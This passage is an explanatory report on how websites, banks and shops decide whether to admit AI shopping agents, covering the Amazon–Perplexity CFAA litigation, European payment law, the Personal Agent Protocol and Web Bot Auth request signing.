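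*Power Ventures* was the obvious obstacle, but the judges said that the earlier court had concentrated on whether Facebook had authorised Power, and had assumed without much analysis that Power had accessed Facebook's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook directly, without passing through a user's machine. The judges found Comet closer to the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 case, which collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant did more than that extension, because it clicked as well as read, but neither company's servers contacted the platform's.

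Amazon made its strongest reply in its petition for a rehearing. It argued that a user may say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's software then picks Amazon, uses the customer's stored login and clicks through to the purchase. On these facts, the user never chose to visit Amazon. The objection exposes a weakness in the ruling, which depends more on whose computer sends the request than on who makes the decisions. But a test based on decisions would be harder to apply, because courts would have to work out how much of each purchase the user had chosen. A customer who asks for a particular brand from a particular shop, for example, has chosen nearly all of it.

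Amazon also had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction. According to Cooley, the judges thought its claim that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price was weak and abstract, and its cybersecurity concerns did not convince them. Judge Milan Smith wrote that blocking Perplexity would leave consumers with less choice and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost reported. The judges were ruling on the evidence Amazon had produced so far. Agents can be hijacked, and a host with records of actual losses might persuade another court.

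A software trade association supported the rehearing and complained of "profound uncertainty about when the operator of an agentic AI tool answers" for its conduct (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues, and eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) describes the new filing as relying on contract law instead of hacking law.

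### Agents that browse from the operator's cloud

The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open what would happen if an agent had more autonomy or its operator's servers contacted the website directly. Many agents already contact websites from their operator's servers. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so when it opens a shop's page, the request comes from a computer that Meta controls. This arrangement looks more like the one in *Power Ventures* than like Comet's, and a written demand from the shop might again make further visits unlawful.

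Meta could answer that the user still gives the orders and only rents a computer from Meta to carry them out. Courts have accepted similar arguments. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls a case about a remote video recorder in which a court held that the customers who pressed the button had made the copies, not the company that owned the equipment. Nobody yet knows which comparison courts will accept for cloud agents.

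If the distinction holds, hosts would have the stronger legal remedy against the agents they can more easily block themselves. A shop can recognise requests from a data centre fairly easily, while requests from an agent on a customer's laptop look much like the customer's own. Operators would also have a reason to move their agents onto users' devices, where hosts have more trouble detecting them.

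### Losing in court does not oblige a host to serve the agent

The August decision settled only whether Amazon could get an injunction against Perplexity under two anti-hacking laws. It neither gave Comet's users a right to use an agent in Amazon's store nor ordered Amazon to serve one. A host can still refuse to answer a request it thinks comes from an agent, demand proof that a person is present, or cancel an order. Amazon did not need a court's permission to block Muse, which it did almost seven weeks after losing the appeal.

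A host may therefore be entitled to exclude an agent that it can't detect, while another host may detect every agent but have a legal duty to admit some of them, as European banks do. An injunction matters most to a host that can't detect agents, because a court can order the operator to keep its agent away and punish it for disobeying. Without an injunction, the host has to find the agent in its traffic, and any filter strict enough to catch a well-disguised agent will also block some human customers.

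### What terms of service add

In a footnote, the court said that its decision "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access to Amazon.com" through terms of service for its users. Those terms are a contract, and they can require an agent to identify itself or forbid agents altogether. To enforce them, the host must show that the other side agreed to them, but not that anybody hacked anything. American courts usually require clear notice of the terms and some act of acceptance, such as ticking a box, so a link at the bottom of a page may not bind a visitor who never opens an account.

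It is harder to tell whether a user has accepted a platform's terms when an agent ticks the box. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, partly covers this case. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. An agent that opens an account for a user may therefore accept a rule against agents without the user knowing.

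A host can most easily sue its own customer under its terms, because the customer agreed to them, but it will seldom want to. One customer's use of an agent causes little loss that a court could measure, and closing the account loses the sale. The threat of closure can still work, since a shopper with years of orders, subscriptions and digital purchases in an account may not risk losing it for convenience. But enforcing the terms against customers makes ordinary people answerable for a dispute between two companies. Goldman points out that if websites can easily create such barriers, people may break the rules of sites whose terms they have never read.

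To enforce its terms against the operator, the host needs to show that the operator agreed to them too. LinkedIn did this against hiQ, a company that collected data from its members' public profiles. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting public data did not break the CFAA. But according to Ropes & Gray, the lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data and using fake profiles, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. An operator that opens accounts to test its agent may bind itself this way. Perplexity's old "Buy with Pro" accounts could matter for this reason, although they belonged to a different product.

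If the operator never agreed to any terms, the host may still claim interference with contract, arguing that the operator knowingly led customers to break their contracts. A written demand is useful evidence because the operator can't later say it was unaware of the rule. The host might also claim trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, in this case the host's servers. In 2000 a federal court in California relied on this doctrine to stop a company whose program was sending eBay up to 100,000 requests a day. Three years later the state's Supreme Court decided in *Intel v. Hamidi* that a company must show damage to its computers or to how they work. An agent that loads a few pages to make a purchase would rarely cause such damage.

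None of these claims lets a host exclude an agent quickly and without giving reasons, as a foreign ministry can exclude a diplomat. They take time and require proof of agreement, knowledge or damage. For most hosts, terms of service are more useful for justifying their own decisions, such as blocking an operator or suspending an account, than for winning damages.

### European banks must admit licensed outsiders

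Banks faced a version of this problem long before AI agents. Budgeting apps and payment companies asked people for their online banking passwords, signed in as the customer, and read or clicked through the bank's pages. Banks called this unsafe and tried to block it, and the companies accused the banks of shutting out competitors. The European Union settled the dispute in 2015 with its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which required banks to give such companies access but regulated which companies could have it.

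PSD2 covers account information services, which read a customer's balances and transactions, and payment initiation services, which order payments from the customer's account. A company needs approval from a public financial authority in its home country to offer either service. To initiate payments, it must also hold at least €50,000 in starting capital and carry insurance or a similar guarantee. Approval in one EU country lets it work in all the others. The bank does not choose these companies and can't insist on a contract with them.

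To be admitted, the company first obtains a certificate from an issuer that EU law recognises. The certificate lists the company's authorisation number, the services it may perform and the authority that supervises it. The company presents this certificate whenever it connects to the bank. The bank checks it, then asks the customer to confirm his or her identity, usually with two separate proofs such as a password and a phone. For an online payment, the customer's approval must be tied to the exact amount and the payee, so a company can't obtain consent to pay €20 to a bookshop and then send €200 to someone else.

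The authority vouches for the company, the customer approves the transaction, and the bank checks both. The bank no longer chooses which companies to admit. The United States is in a similar position with delegates to the United Nations, whom it must admit although it did not choose them.

A bank may still refuse, but Article 68 of the directive sets conditions that a foreign ministry does not face when it expels a diplomat. The bank must have "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access by that company. It must tell the customer why, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless this would compromise security or break another law. It must also report the incident at once to its regulator, which assesses the case, and it must restore access when the reasons no longer apply.

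If an unauthorised payment goes through, the bank normally refunds the customer by the end of the next business day, and the payment company must compensate the bank if the company was at fault. This rule matters as much as the certificates, because a host that must admit strangers can fairly object to paying for their mistakes. PSD2 gives the bank a claim against a company whose insurance a regulator has checked.

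Banks continued to resist after PSD2 required them to admit outside services. They could comply formally but make the services tiresome to use, for example by sending customers through extra screens or making them type in their own account numbers. In 2020 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's bank regulators, published an opinion on which of these steps were illegal obstacles. In November 2025 the European Parliament and the member governments provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation to replace much of PSD2. The regulation keeps the duty to admit, bans specified obstacles, and gives customers a dashboard where they can see and withdraw the permissions they have granted. PSD2's access rules continue to apply until the new ones take effect.

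PSD2 does not give shopping agents a right to enter shops, since it covers only payment accounts. An operator that wanted its agent to pay directly from a customer's bank account would need a licence or a licensed partner, and the customer would normally still have to approve the payment. PSD2's approach also depends on public authorities that know how to judge whether a payment company is safe. No authority yet licenses shopping agents, and setting the requirements would be harder than for payment companies, because an agent's behaviour can change with its model, its instructions and the pages it reads.

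### The stalled American rule

Congress gave Americans a right to their financial data in section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but left the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issued a rule in October 2024. The rule would have required banks to share a customer's data with any company the customer had authorised, free of charge and through an interface built for software. The company did not need a licence under the rule, but it had to make certain promises about how it would use the data, and the customer's authorisation lasted at most a year. A bank could refuse a company over a specific security risk if it applied its standards consistently.

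Banks sued the day the bureau finished the rule. Under new leadership, the bureau first agreed with the banks that the rule was unlawful, then decided to rewrite it. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it finished reconsidering it. Meanwhile, access depends largely on private agreements. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, negotiated fees in 2025 with the companies that fetch data for most financial apps.

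Part of the dispute is over who counts as a consumer's representative, which matters for AI agents too. The Dodd-Frank Act defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". The banks argued that this phrase covers only someone with a legal duty of loyalty to the customer, such as a guardian, and not a technology company with interests of its own. The bureau's original rule read it more broadly. If the banks are right, a customer's consent alone would not make a company the customer's representative, and an operator that earns commissions from the shops its agent visits would have trouble qualifying.

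### Dominant hosts that run rival agents

Outside banking, a duty to admit agents is most likely to come from competition law, which limits how a dominant company may treat its rivals. Amazon is an obvious target for a competition claim. It offers its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and a service called "Buy for Me". In August 2025 it added agents and crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to the automated visitors that its robots.txt file asks to stay away. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors two months later that the company was talking to possible partners about outside agents. Amazon could therefore end up admitting the agents that accept its terms and refusing those that compete with it most directly.

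US law would make this hard to challenge. Even a monopolist may generally choose whom it deals with, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* in 2004. The main exception comes from a 1985 case about ski areas in Aspen. The owner of three of them ended a profitable joint ticket with its only local rival and refused to sell the rival its own passes, even at full price. Perplexity never had a settled arrangement of that kind with Amazon. A rival would have a better argument if Amazon admitted the rival's agent for several years and expelled it once Amazon's own agent was ready.

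European law is more favourable to the excluded company. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make it work with an app from the energy company Enel X for finding and booking charging stations, and Italy's competition authority had fined Google €102 million. Under an older test, Enel X would have had to show that it could not do business without Android Auto. The court held that this test does not apply when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use as well. A refusal can then be illegal even if access would only make the rival's app more attractive to consumers.

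The court also said that such a company may refuse access if it would endanger the security or integrity of the platform, or if it would be technically impossible. If the company just hasn't built the necessary software yet, it must normally do so within a reasonable time, and may ask for an appropriate payment. Amazon would probably rely on security, and would then have to show why an agent that identified itself and accepted limits would still be dangerous. The rival would first have to prove that Amazon is dominant in the relevant market, and that a store open to outside sellers is also a platform for outside agents. No court has yet ruled on that second point.

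The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes some duties on very large platforms without requiring proof of dominance, and it has covered Amazon's marketplace since 2023. Article 6(9) requires Amazon to give a customer's data, free of charge and in real time, to a third party the customer has authorised. An agent could obtain a shopper's order history this way, but the Act does not require Amazon to let the agent place orders.

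## Setting the terms of admission

Few hosts outside European banking have a legal duty to admit an agent, so most had to decide for themselves what to do when Meta released Muse in September 2026. By late October some large companies had blocked agents, some had welcomed them, and several banks let them look at accounts but not move money.

### Amazon and Shopify

Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, on Sunday 20 September, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from it entirely. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Meta had declined the request, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, and customers who sent Muse to Amazon now got a pop-up saying the agent was not authorised.

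Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, and Amazon complained that Muse did not do so when making purchases. Amazon also objected that Muse could open a customer's account pages and order history if the customer asked. Deutscher reported that, in Amazon's view, this put "an undisclosed third party" inside customer accounts.

The customer had agreed to that, and may not mind sharing an order history with Meta. But Deutscher notes that Meta could in theory read the data on users' Muse machines, and that in September it was still testing a version that would make this impossible. Amazon's privacy concern was therefore reasonable, though Meta's engineers may be able to resolve it.

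Amazon might still block Muse if it identified itself, because TechSpot reported that Amazon was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. If a label only makes an agent easier to refuse, operators have little reason to add one. Amazon also has advertising revenue to protect, which TechSpot put at $68 billion in 2025, about a tenth of the company's total revenue. Amazon was still blocking agents on 10 November, according to Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026).

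Shopify, whose software runs online shops for independent merchants, welcomed Muse. In *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, Goswami (2026) expected retailers to divide according to how they make money, with Amazon among those that want human visitors because they earn money from advertisements and add-on sales. Shopify earns subscriptions and fees from its merchants, so a sale through an agent is worth about as much to it as any other sale.

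Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026) describes tools the company has also built for agents. With WebMCP, a web page offers an agent named functions, such as adding an item to the basket, so the agent doesn't have to find and click the right button. Hunt (2026), in *Your Store Is 'Agent-Ready' By Default, We Tested 122 Shopify Stores*, found that agents in many of these shops could build a checkout but still couldn't answer basic questions about delivery or cancellation, which a customer may want answered before approving a purchase.

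### Banks that let agents look but not pay

Banks had less time to choose, because personal agents were already working in customers' accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October that banks had detected them there. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that four of the biggest American banks now turn away agents that try to use a customer's login.

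The banks' policies differ in detail, according to 金融界's *划清界限* (2026), an article on a Chinese finance site. The broker Charles Schwab blocks several agents every week, but it also runs a dedicated server where outside models can look up balances and research, though not transfer funds. JPMorgan Chase rejects any agent that tries to sign in with a customer's bank credentials, and Bank of America forbids agents to move money. Other banks were rewriting their terms of service to ban agents, according to Barmann (2026), in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*.

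Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, gave liability as the reason. Neither the bank nor the customer controls a third party's agent, and nobody has settled who pays if it makes a mistake. This argument is stronger for a bank than for most shops, because a shop can take back a sofa, but money sent to a fraudster often can't be recovered. European payment law addresses this concern by giving the bank a claim against the payment company at fault. An American bank that has no contract with an agent's operator can't count on having a similar claim.

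Mercury, a financial technology company, viewed the risk differently and lets its customers' agents request transfers as well as check balances and sort expenses. It sends the money only after the request has passed the account's own approval rules. A business that requires two people to approve large payments, for example, could keep that protection when an agent makes the request. Mercury's own system applies the rules, so they work even if someone has hijacked the agent.

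### Paid entry, missing connections and mistaken blocks

金融界 reported that Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, admits only agents whose operators pay. Yelp earns much of its money from advertising, and a person who gets the reviews through an agent may never see the ads. Yelp also has a contract with each paying operator, which it can enforce directly.

According to the same article, Delta Air Lines no longer lets customers book flights with agents. That may mean only that Delta lacks an integration (a connection built for agents), not that it has decided against them, and a customer whose booking fails can't easily tell which. The operator needs to know whether an airline has refused agents or only lacks an integration, because in the second case the airline may be glad to discuss one.

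Some hosts also turn agents away by mistake. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) distinguishes websites that block agents deliberately from those whose security software mistakes them for scrapers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk. Such software typically looks for requests from data centres and visitors that move faster than people. Muse browses from Meta's cloud, so it can set off a filter that a shop bought years earlier to stop scrapers. The shop may then lose a sale it wanted without knowing. A host that wants agents' business needs to adjust its filter as well as its terms.

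### What robots.txt leaves out

Many website owners publish rules for automated visitors in robots.txt, a plain text file that dates from 1994. The owner lists crawlers by name, or uses an asterisk for all of them, and gives the parts of the site they should not fetch, such as "Disallow: /checkout" for the checkout pages. Some crawlers read the file first and comply, but nothing forces them to. The internet standard for the file, published in 2022, states that its rules do not authorise or deny access.

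Robots.txt suits crawlers because they visit on their operator's schedule and collect pages for the operator's own use. An agent sent to buy a kettle is running an errand for one person, so its operator can argue that it is more like a browser, which has never had to consult the file. Google has long told site owners that its tools generally ignore robots.txt when a user requests a page. Hosts can reply that an agent may open a hundred pages in the time a person opens three, and that the host pays to serve every page. That is a good reason to limit an agent's speed, but the standard has no rule for speed.

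A larger problem is that robots.txt covers only which addresses a named program may fetch. A hotel can't use it to let an agent see a booking once the guest has signed in, or to require the guest's approval for a cancellation. An agent that gives an ordinary browser's name won't match any entry written for agents. A host may still be able to use the file as evidence in court, much like a written demand.

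### How the Personal Agent Protocol works

On 6 October 2026, Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents for businesses, announced an alternative, an open standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy". According to its website, hosts must currently either block an agent or let it sign in as the user and do anything the user can. Poppy offers intermediate steps. The website illustrates them with an invented clothing shop, Manzanita Supply, whose customer asks a personal agent called Atlas to return a jacket.

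Manzanita publishes a file called poppy.json at a fixed address on its site. The file identifies the company and specifies how software starts a session, how customers sign in, and which interfaces an agent can use. Atlas then checks a second file, on Manzanita's sign-in server, to confirm that the server lists Manzanita's domain as one it serves. Without this check, a fake shop could name the real sign-in server in its own file, and Atlas might give the fake shop a token meant for the real shop.

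Atlas begins as a guest. A guest agent can check stock or ask about the returns policy without anyone signing in, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) on poppy.md, an independent site that tracks the standard. Manzanita issues a short-lived session token that covers both its software interfaces and conversations with its own agent. Atlas can also browse the website in the same session, so Manzanita can connect an early question with a later return.

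*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes a toolkit for building both sides of such a visit. The agent signs its request to open a session. On most interfaces, it must also prove with each request that it holds the matching private key, so a thief who copied only the session token could not use it. The agent gives each company a different identifier for the same user, so companies cannot use the identifier to match their records.

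To return the jacket, Atlas needs access to the customer's order. The customer signs in on Manzanita's own page through OAuth and chooses what access to grant. A company may also let agents sign in with an email address and password, and it can give those sign-ins narrower permissions than OAuth sign-ins. This would suit a company that will accept passwords from agents but doesn't want agents that sign in with them to change anything.

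In the website's first example, Manzanita offered one permission to read and another to make changes. The version 1.0 example, shown in PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), has separate permissions for seeing orders, changing orders, handling saved addresses, and using the website while signed in. The company describes each permission in ordinary language and can mark it as involving personal data or irreversible changes. A customer can grant less than the company offers, but not more.

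These limits also apply when the agent uses ordinary web pages. The agent's browser proves which session it belongs to, and the company uses a cookie to recognise it on every page. Manzanita could therefore show Atlas the order but refuse the click that starts a return.

A company can require separate approval for consequential actions. Charles's toolkit includes an extension for this called Operations. The company proposes a numbered version of an action, the user approves that exact version, the agent confirms it, and the company carries it out at most once. A user can also approve a standing permission with set limits, such as reordering coffee whenever the price stays below $20. PyTorchKR lists signed approvals as a feature still planned for after version 1.0, so a company may want to ask the user directly before an expensive or irreversible step.

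A customer's grant lasts until the customer or the company revokes it. Charles notes that the permissions of the token behind it can also be reduced. If Manzanita becomes worried about Atlas, it could withdraw Atlas's permission to make changes but still let Atlas track the order.

### Who uses Poppy so far

The standard went from draft 0.1 on 9 October to version 1.0, which Sierra announced on 13 November. Lane (2026), in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*, counted four drafts in a month. By November more than 100 companies had signed up as design partners, though a design partner may only be helping to test the standard.

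Most of Poppy's reach comes from two companies. Shopify automatically publishes the file for every shop it runs. Those shops are in more than 175 countries, according to *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接* (葉, 2026). Meta has switched Poppy on for all Muse users, and Muse looks for the file first on every site it visits.

Shopify's merchants didn't have to do anything to publish the file, so many of them probably never decided to invite agents. The number of shops that publish it is therefore a poor measure of how many merchants want agents. Amazon's "Buy for Me" also enrolled shops without asking, but a Shopify merchant at least keeps its own listings and has chosen Shopify to run its shop.

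Individual companies have gone less far. Mercury and Turkish Airlines already use Poppy. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and bookings and find business-class upgrades for members of its loyalty programme, who must approve before paying. Sierra's announcement also named the lender Synchrony as a user, but PyTorchKR noted that it described the company as still exploring what agents could do.

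Draft 0.4 is incompatible with version 1.0, so an agent built only for 1.0 cannot use files that follow the draft. On 17 November PyTorchKR checked the files of three Shopify shops and Mercury, and all four followed draft 0.4. Shopify generates its shops' files automatically, so its other shops may well have followed the draft that day too.

Version 1.0 also has no payments tied to a user's approval and no push notifications, which an airline could use to alert an agent to a delay. These gaps matter most to hosts that want agents to complete purchases. Turkish Airlines was still working on letting customers finish buying a ticket without leaving the conversation.

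Amazon, Google and Anthropic were not among the partners on 11 October, according to poppy.md, though OpenAI had joined two days earlier. Amazon is the host whose refusal attracted the most attention. Google and Anthropic already back related standards, and Poppy can use Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) compares six such standards, including shopping and payment schemes, and predicts that some will merge or fade. A rival called PACT, which also deals with a customer's consent, appeared on the same day as Poppy.

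Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, doubts that the standard will leave control with each company, because most customers will accept the recommended permissions and whoever sets those defaults will decide what agents usually do. Poppy partly answers this by letting each company choose the permissions it offers. Neely's other objection is harder to answer, because a protocol can record who may enter but doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Wurster refused to let agents move money at Schwab for that reason, and adopting Poppy would not resolve the problem.

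### Terms for a hotel

The Poppy website suggests how a hotel might divide access. Any agent could search for rooms, but it could see reservations only after the guest signed in, and book only with the guest's approval. The table extends this to cancellation and adds limits and grounds for withdrawing access. Its figures are invented for illustration.

| Action | Proof the hotel requires | Limit | Ground for withdrawal |
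|---|---|---|---|
| Search for rooms | An open guest session, with no proof about the user | Public prices only, and 30 searches a minute for each operator | The operator keeps exceeding the limit or copies the full price calendar |
| View a booking | The guest signs in on the hotel's page and grants read access | That guest's bookings, without card or passport numbers, for 90 days | The guest ends the permission, or the agent tries to open someone else's booking |
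| Book a room | The guest signs in and approves the exact room, dates, price and cancellation terms | Two open bookings and $1,500 in total | Guests dispute the agent's bookings, or the agent keeps reserving rooms it later cancels |
| Cancel a booking | The guest signs in and confirms in the hotel's app after seeing the refund | One booking for each confirmation | The agent gets around the confirmation, or guests report cancellations they did not want |

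The search limit applies to each operator rather than each session, because an agent that reached a session limit could open another session. The hotel must therefore know which operator sent the agent. It could learn this from a signed request.

For viewing a booking, the hotel could instead copy Turkish Airlines, which lets an agent retrieve a reservation with its number and the passenger's surname. That is convenient, but both details appear in the confirmation email, so an agent with access to the guest's inbox could open the booking even if the guest never meant to allow it. Signing in gives the hotel better evidence of what the guest wants.

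Suppose a guest approves an offer of three nights at $180, or $540 in total. If the price rises to $200 before the agent confirms, the hotel must propose a new version for $600 and the guest must approve again. If the connection drops after the agent confirms, the agent can resend the confirmation without booking a second room. The $1,500 limit catches larger mistakes, such as an agent reading "3 nights" as "30" and asking for a $5,400 stay.

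Cancelling needs stronger proof than booking, even though booking costs money. A guest can usually cancel an unwanted booking within the free period, but a room released on a busy weekend may be gone within minutes. The hotel should offer separate permissions for booking and cancelling rather than a single permission to make changes. It should also avoid asking the guest to confirm a cancellation by email, because an agent that can read the guest's inbox could confirm it itself.

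Free cancellation also creates a risk for the hotel. An agent might reserve rooms at five hotels while its user decides, then cancel four of the bookings. A person could do the same, but few people bother, and an agent can do it for thousands of users at once. The limit of two open bookings helps only if it applies to each guest, and the hotel would also need to track how often each operator's agents cancel.

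The hotel can withdraw each permission separately. If guests dispute several bookings made by one operator's agents, the hotel can stop those agents from booking but still let them search and show guests their reservations. If the trouble comes from one guest's instructions, the hotel can revoke the agents' permission to act for that guest without affecting the operator's other users.

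## Checking which operator sent the agent

A limit of 30 searches a minute for each operator works only if the hotel can tell whose agent is searching. Hosts have long identified operators by the name a program sends and the internet address it comes from. An impostor can copy the name, and many users may share the address, so engineers at Cloudflare and Google are drafting a standard that lets agents sign their requests.

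### Names and addresses

Most programs that request a web page send a user-agent string, the line of text that Perplexity declined to make distinctive. Google's agents send one that contains "Google-Agent" and the names of a browser and an operating system. Google publishes the exact wording, so anyone running a scraper can easily copy it into their own requests.

Even an honest operator may not want the user-agent string to name only its agent. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, note that an agent may run an ordinary copy of a browser, and its operator may want it to identify itself as that browser so that pages display properly. The operator can name both the browser and the agent in the string, as Google does, but the host still can't tell whether the agent's name is true.

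An IP address is harder to fake, because the host sends the page to that address and a program that gave a false one would never receive it. Some operators therefore publish lists of the addresses their agents use. But Cloudflare noted that companies renting the same infrastructure may share an address, and that the addresses change when the infrastructure does. An operator can buy its own addresses, but these are expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

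A shop also can't learn much about individual users from an address. Thousands of people's agents may reach the shop from the same few addresses, so blocking one address to stop a single abuser may turn away many other customers.

An operator could instead agree on a password with each host. That is practical for a few hosts, but not for an agent that may visit any shop on the web.

### How Web Bot Auth works

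Cloudflare proposed the Web Bot Auth protocol in May 2025. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general 2024 standard for signing web requests. The operator generates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a file, called a key directory, at a fixed location on its website. Its agent signs each request with the private key and adds three lines that carry the signature and tell the host how to check it.

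The table breaks down a simplified request from an invented operator, agent.example, to an invented shop, shop.example. The rows from "created" to "tag" are part of the Signature-Input line.

| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `GET /kettles` | The agent wants to read the page of kettles |
| `Host: shop.example` | The site that should answer |
| `User-Agent: Chrome ExampleAgent/1.0` | The browser's name and the agent's name, which anyone could copy |
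| `Signature-Agent: sig="agent.example"` | Where the shop can find the operator's public keys |
| `Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent")` | What the agent signed: the shop's name and the line above |
| `created=1796126400` | When the agent signed, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here noon UTC on 1 December 2026) |
| `expires=1796126700` | When the signature stops being valid, five minutes later |
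| `keyid="ba3e64"` | A code computed from the public key, which shows the shop which key to use |
| `tag="web-bot-auth"` | The purpose of the signature |
| `Signature: sig=:abc:` | The signature itself, which in practice is much longer |

When the request arrives, the shop gets the keys that agent.example publishes, or uses a recent stored copy, and picks the key that matches the code. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature against that text. Because the shop puts its own name in that text, a signature that the agent made for a different shop will fail.

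The shop also checks that the current time falls between the two time stamps and that the tag is correct. The tag prevents someone from reusing a signature that the operator made with the same key for another purpose. The agent's signature also covers the time stamps and the tag, so a thief can't extend the expiry.

If all of this matches, the shop can log, limit or block agent.example much as it would an IP address. The shop needs no earlier contact with the operator, whereas OAuth normally requires the operator to register first.

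Until the shop has fetched the keys, the name in the Signature-Agent line is only a claim. If the directory is offline, the shop can't confirm the claim, but that doesn't mean the name is forged. Meunier and Major recommend recording such a request as "unverified" and letting the shop's ordinary bot filter handle it.

The protocol is not yet a standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a draft on 1 September 2026. That draft expires on 5 March 2027, and the group may change or replace it before then. The format has already changed, and some agents still send the Signature-Agent line in an older form, which hosts may choose to accept.

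### Copied signatures and stolen keys

The signature in the table covers the shop's name, but not the page or the action. In what engineers call a replay, someone who obtained a copy of the signature, perhaps from a poorly protected log, could attach it to any other request to the same shop within the five minutes. The shop might then receive an order for 1,000 kettles with a valid signature from agent.example.

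The agent can limit the damage by also signing the action and the page. If it submits a form, it can sign a code computed from the form's contents so that nobody can alter them. The draft requires none of this and recommends only that signatures expire within 24 hours.

To stop a thief from sending the same order twice, the shop can give the agent a one-time number to sign and refuse any request that repeats it. A large shop would have to share its record of used numbers among all its servers, and the draft lets each host decide whether to use these numbers. A host can also refuse a request and tell the agent what to sign before trying again, so a shop could accept the minimal signature for searches and demand a fuller one for purchases.

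Operators should also replace their keys regularly. The operator publishes the new key beside the old one in its directory, switches its agent to the new key, and later deletes the old one. Hosts still recognise the agent because they identify it by the directory's address, which stays the same.

Deleting a stolen key takes effect more slowly, because hosts store a copy of the directory to avoid fetching it for every request. The draft's example lets them keep the copy for a day. If a shop saves the directory at 9 a.m. and the operator deletes a stolen key at 10, the shop may still accept new requests signed by the thief until 9 the next morning.

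The protocol gives the operator no way to warn the shop sooner. Meunier and Major write that removing a key "is not a revocation mechanism", and they do not define one. Storing keys for less time would help, but hosts would then depend more on the directory being online. A host also must not discard its stored keys just because the directory fails to load, or a brief outage could make an operator's agents unrecognisable everywhere at once.

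The draft also warns hosts about mistakes in their own checks. Suppose a shop keeps every operator's keys in one list without noting where each key came from. An impostor visits once under its own name, so the shop stores its key. On the next visit it claims to come from Google but signs with the same key. The shop finds the key in its list and accepts the signature. Since the shop never contacts Google's directory, Google can't detect the fraud.

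Fetching keys also carries a risk, because the visitor chooses the address. A malicious visitor could give the address of a machine inside the shop's network, and the shop's server might then send a request to a system that outsiders can't reach. The visitor could also point to a directory that is enormous or never finishes loading. Hosts should refuse internal addresses and limit the file's size and how long they wait for it. A small shop is unlikely to build all this correctly and may do better to have a security company check signatures.

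### Google-Agent

Google uses the name Google-Agent for agents that run on its infrastructure and browse or act when a user asks them to. According to Google, each of their requests contains that name and comes from an address on a published list. Some also carry a signature under the identity agent.bot.goog.

Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* tells hosts to keep checking names and addresses, because Google does not yet sign every request. An impostor can therefore leave out the signature, and the host has to catch it by its address. Once an operator signs every request, a host can refuse any unsigned request that uses the operator's name.

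Google also suggests that, when speed matters, a host can send the page before checking the signature and apply any penalty to later requests. This is reasonable for a search page, but a host should check the signature before accepting a booking or payment, because a later penalty would not undo it.

On 17 November 2026, Google published a guide for hosts that want to admit Google-Agent. It lists six reasons why the agent's requests may fail even after a host has decided to allow them. Google had documented the agent since March, but Rijo (2026) notes in *Google lists six ways sites still block its AI agent* that the earlier pages did not tell site owners what to change.

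Some of the failures come from the host's own rules. A broader rule, such as a ban on traffic from data centres or on all AI agents, may take effect before the exception does. The exception may also cover the home page but leave out search, the shopping basket, booking or the background requests these rely on.

Others come from protections designed with human visitors in mind. A form may still show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots. The host may also limit each IP address to roughly what one person needs, although many of Google's users share a pool of addresses. If a shop allows 60 requests a minute from one address, and 20 users' agents each make four requests from it in one minute, the shop will refuse 20 of the 80 even though no user did anything unusual.

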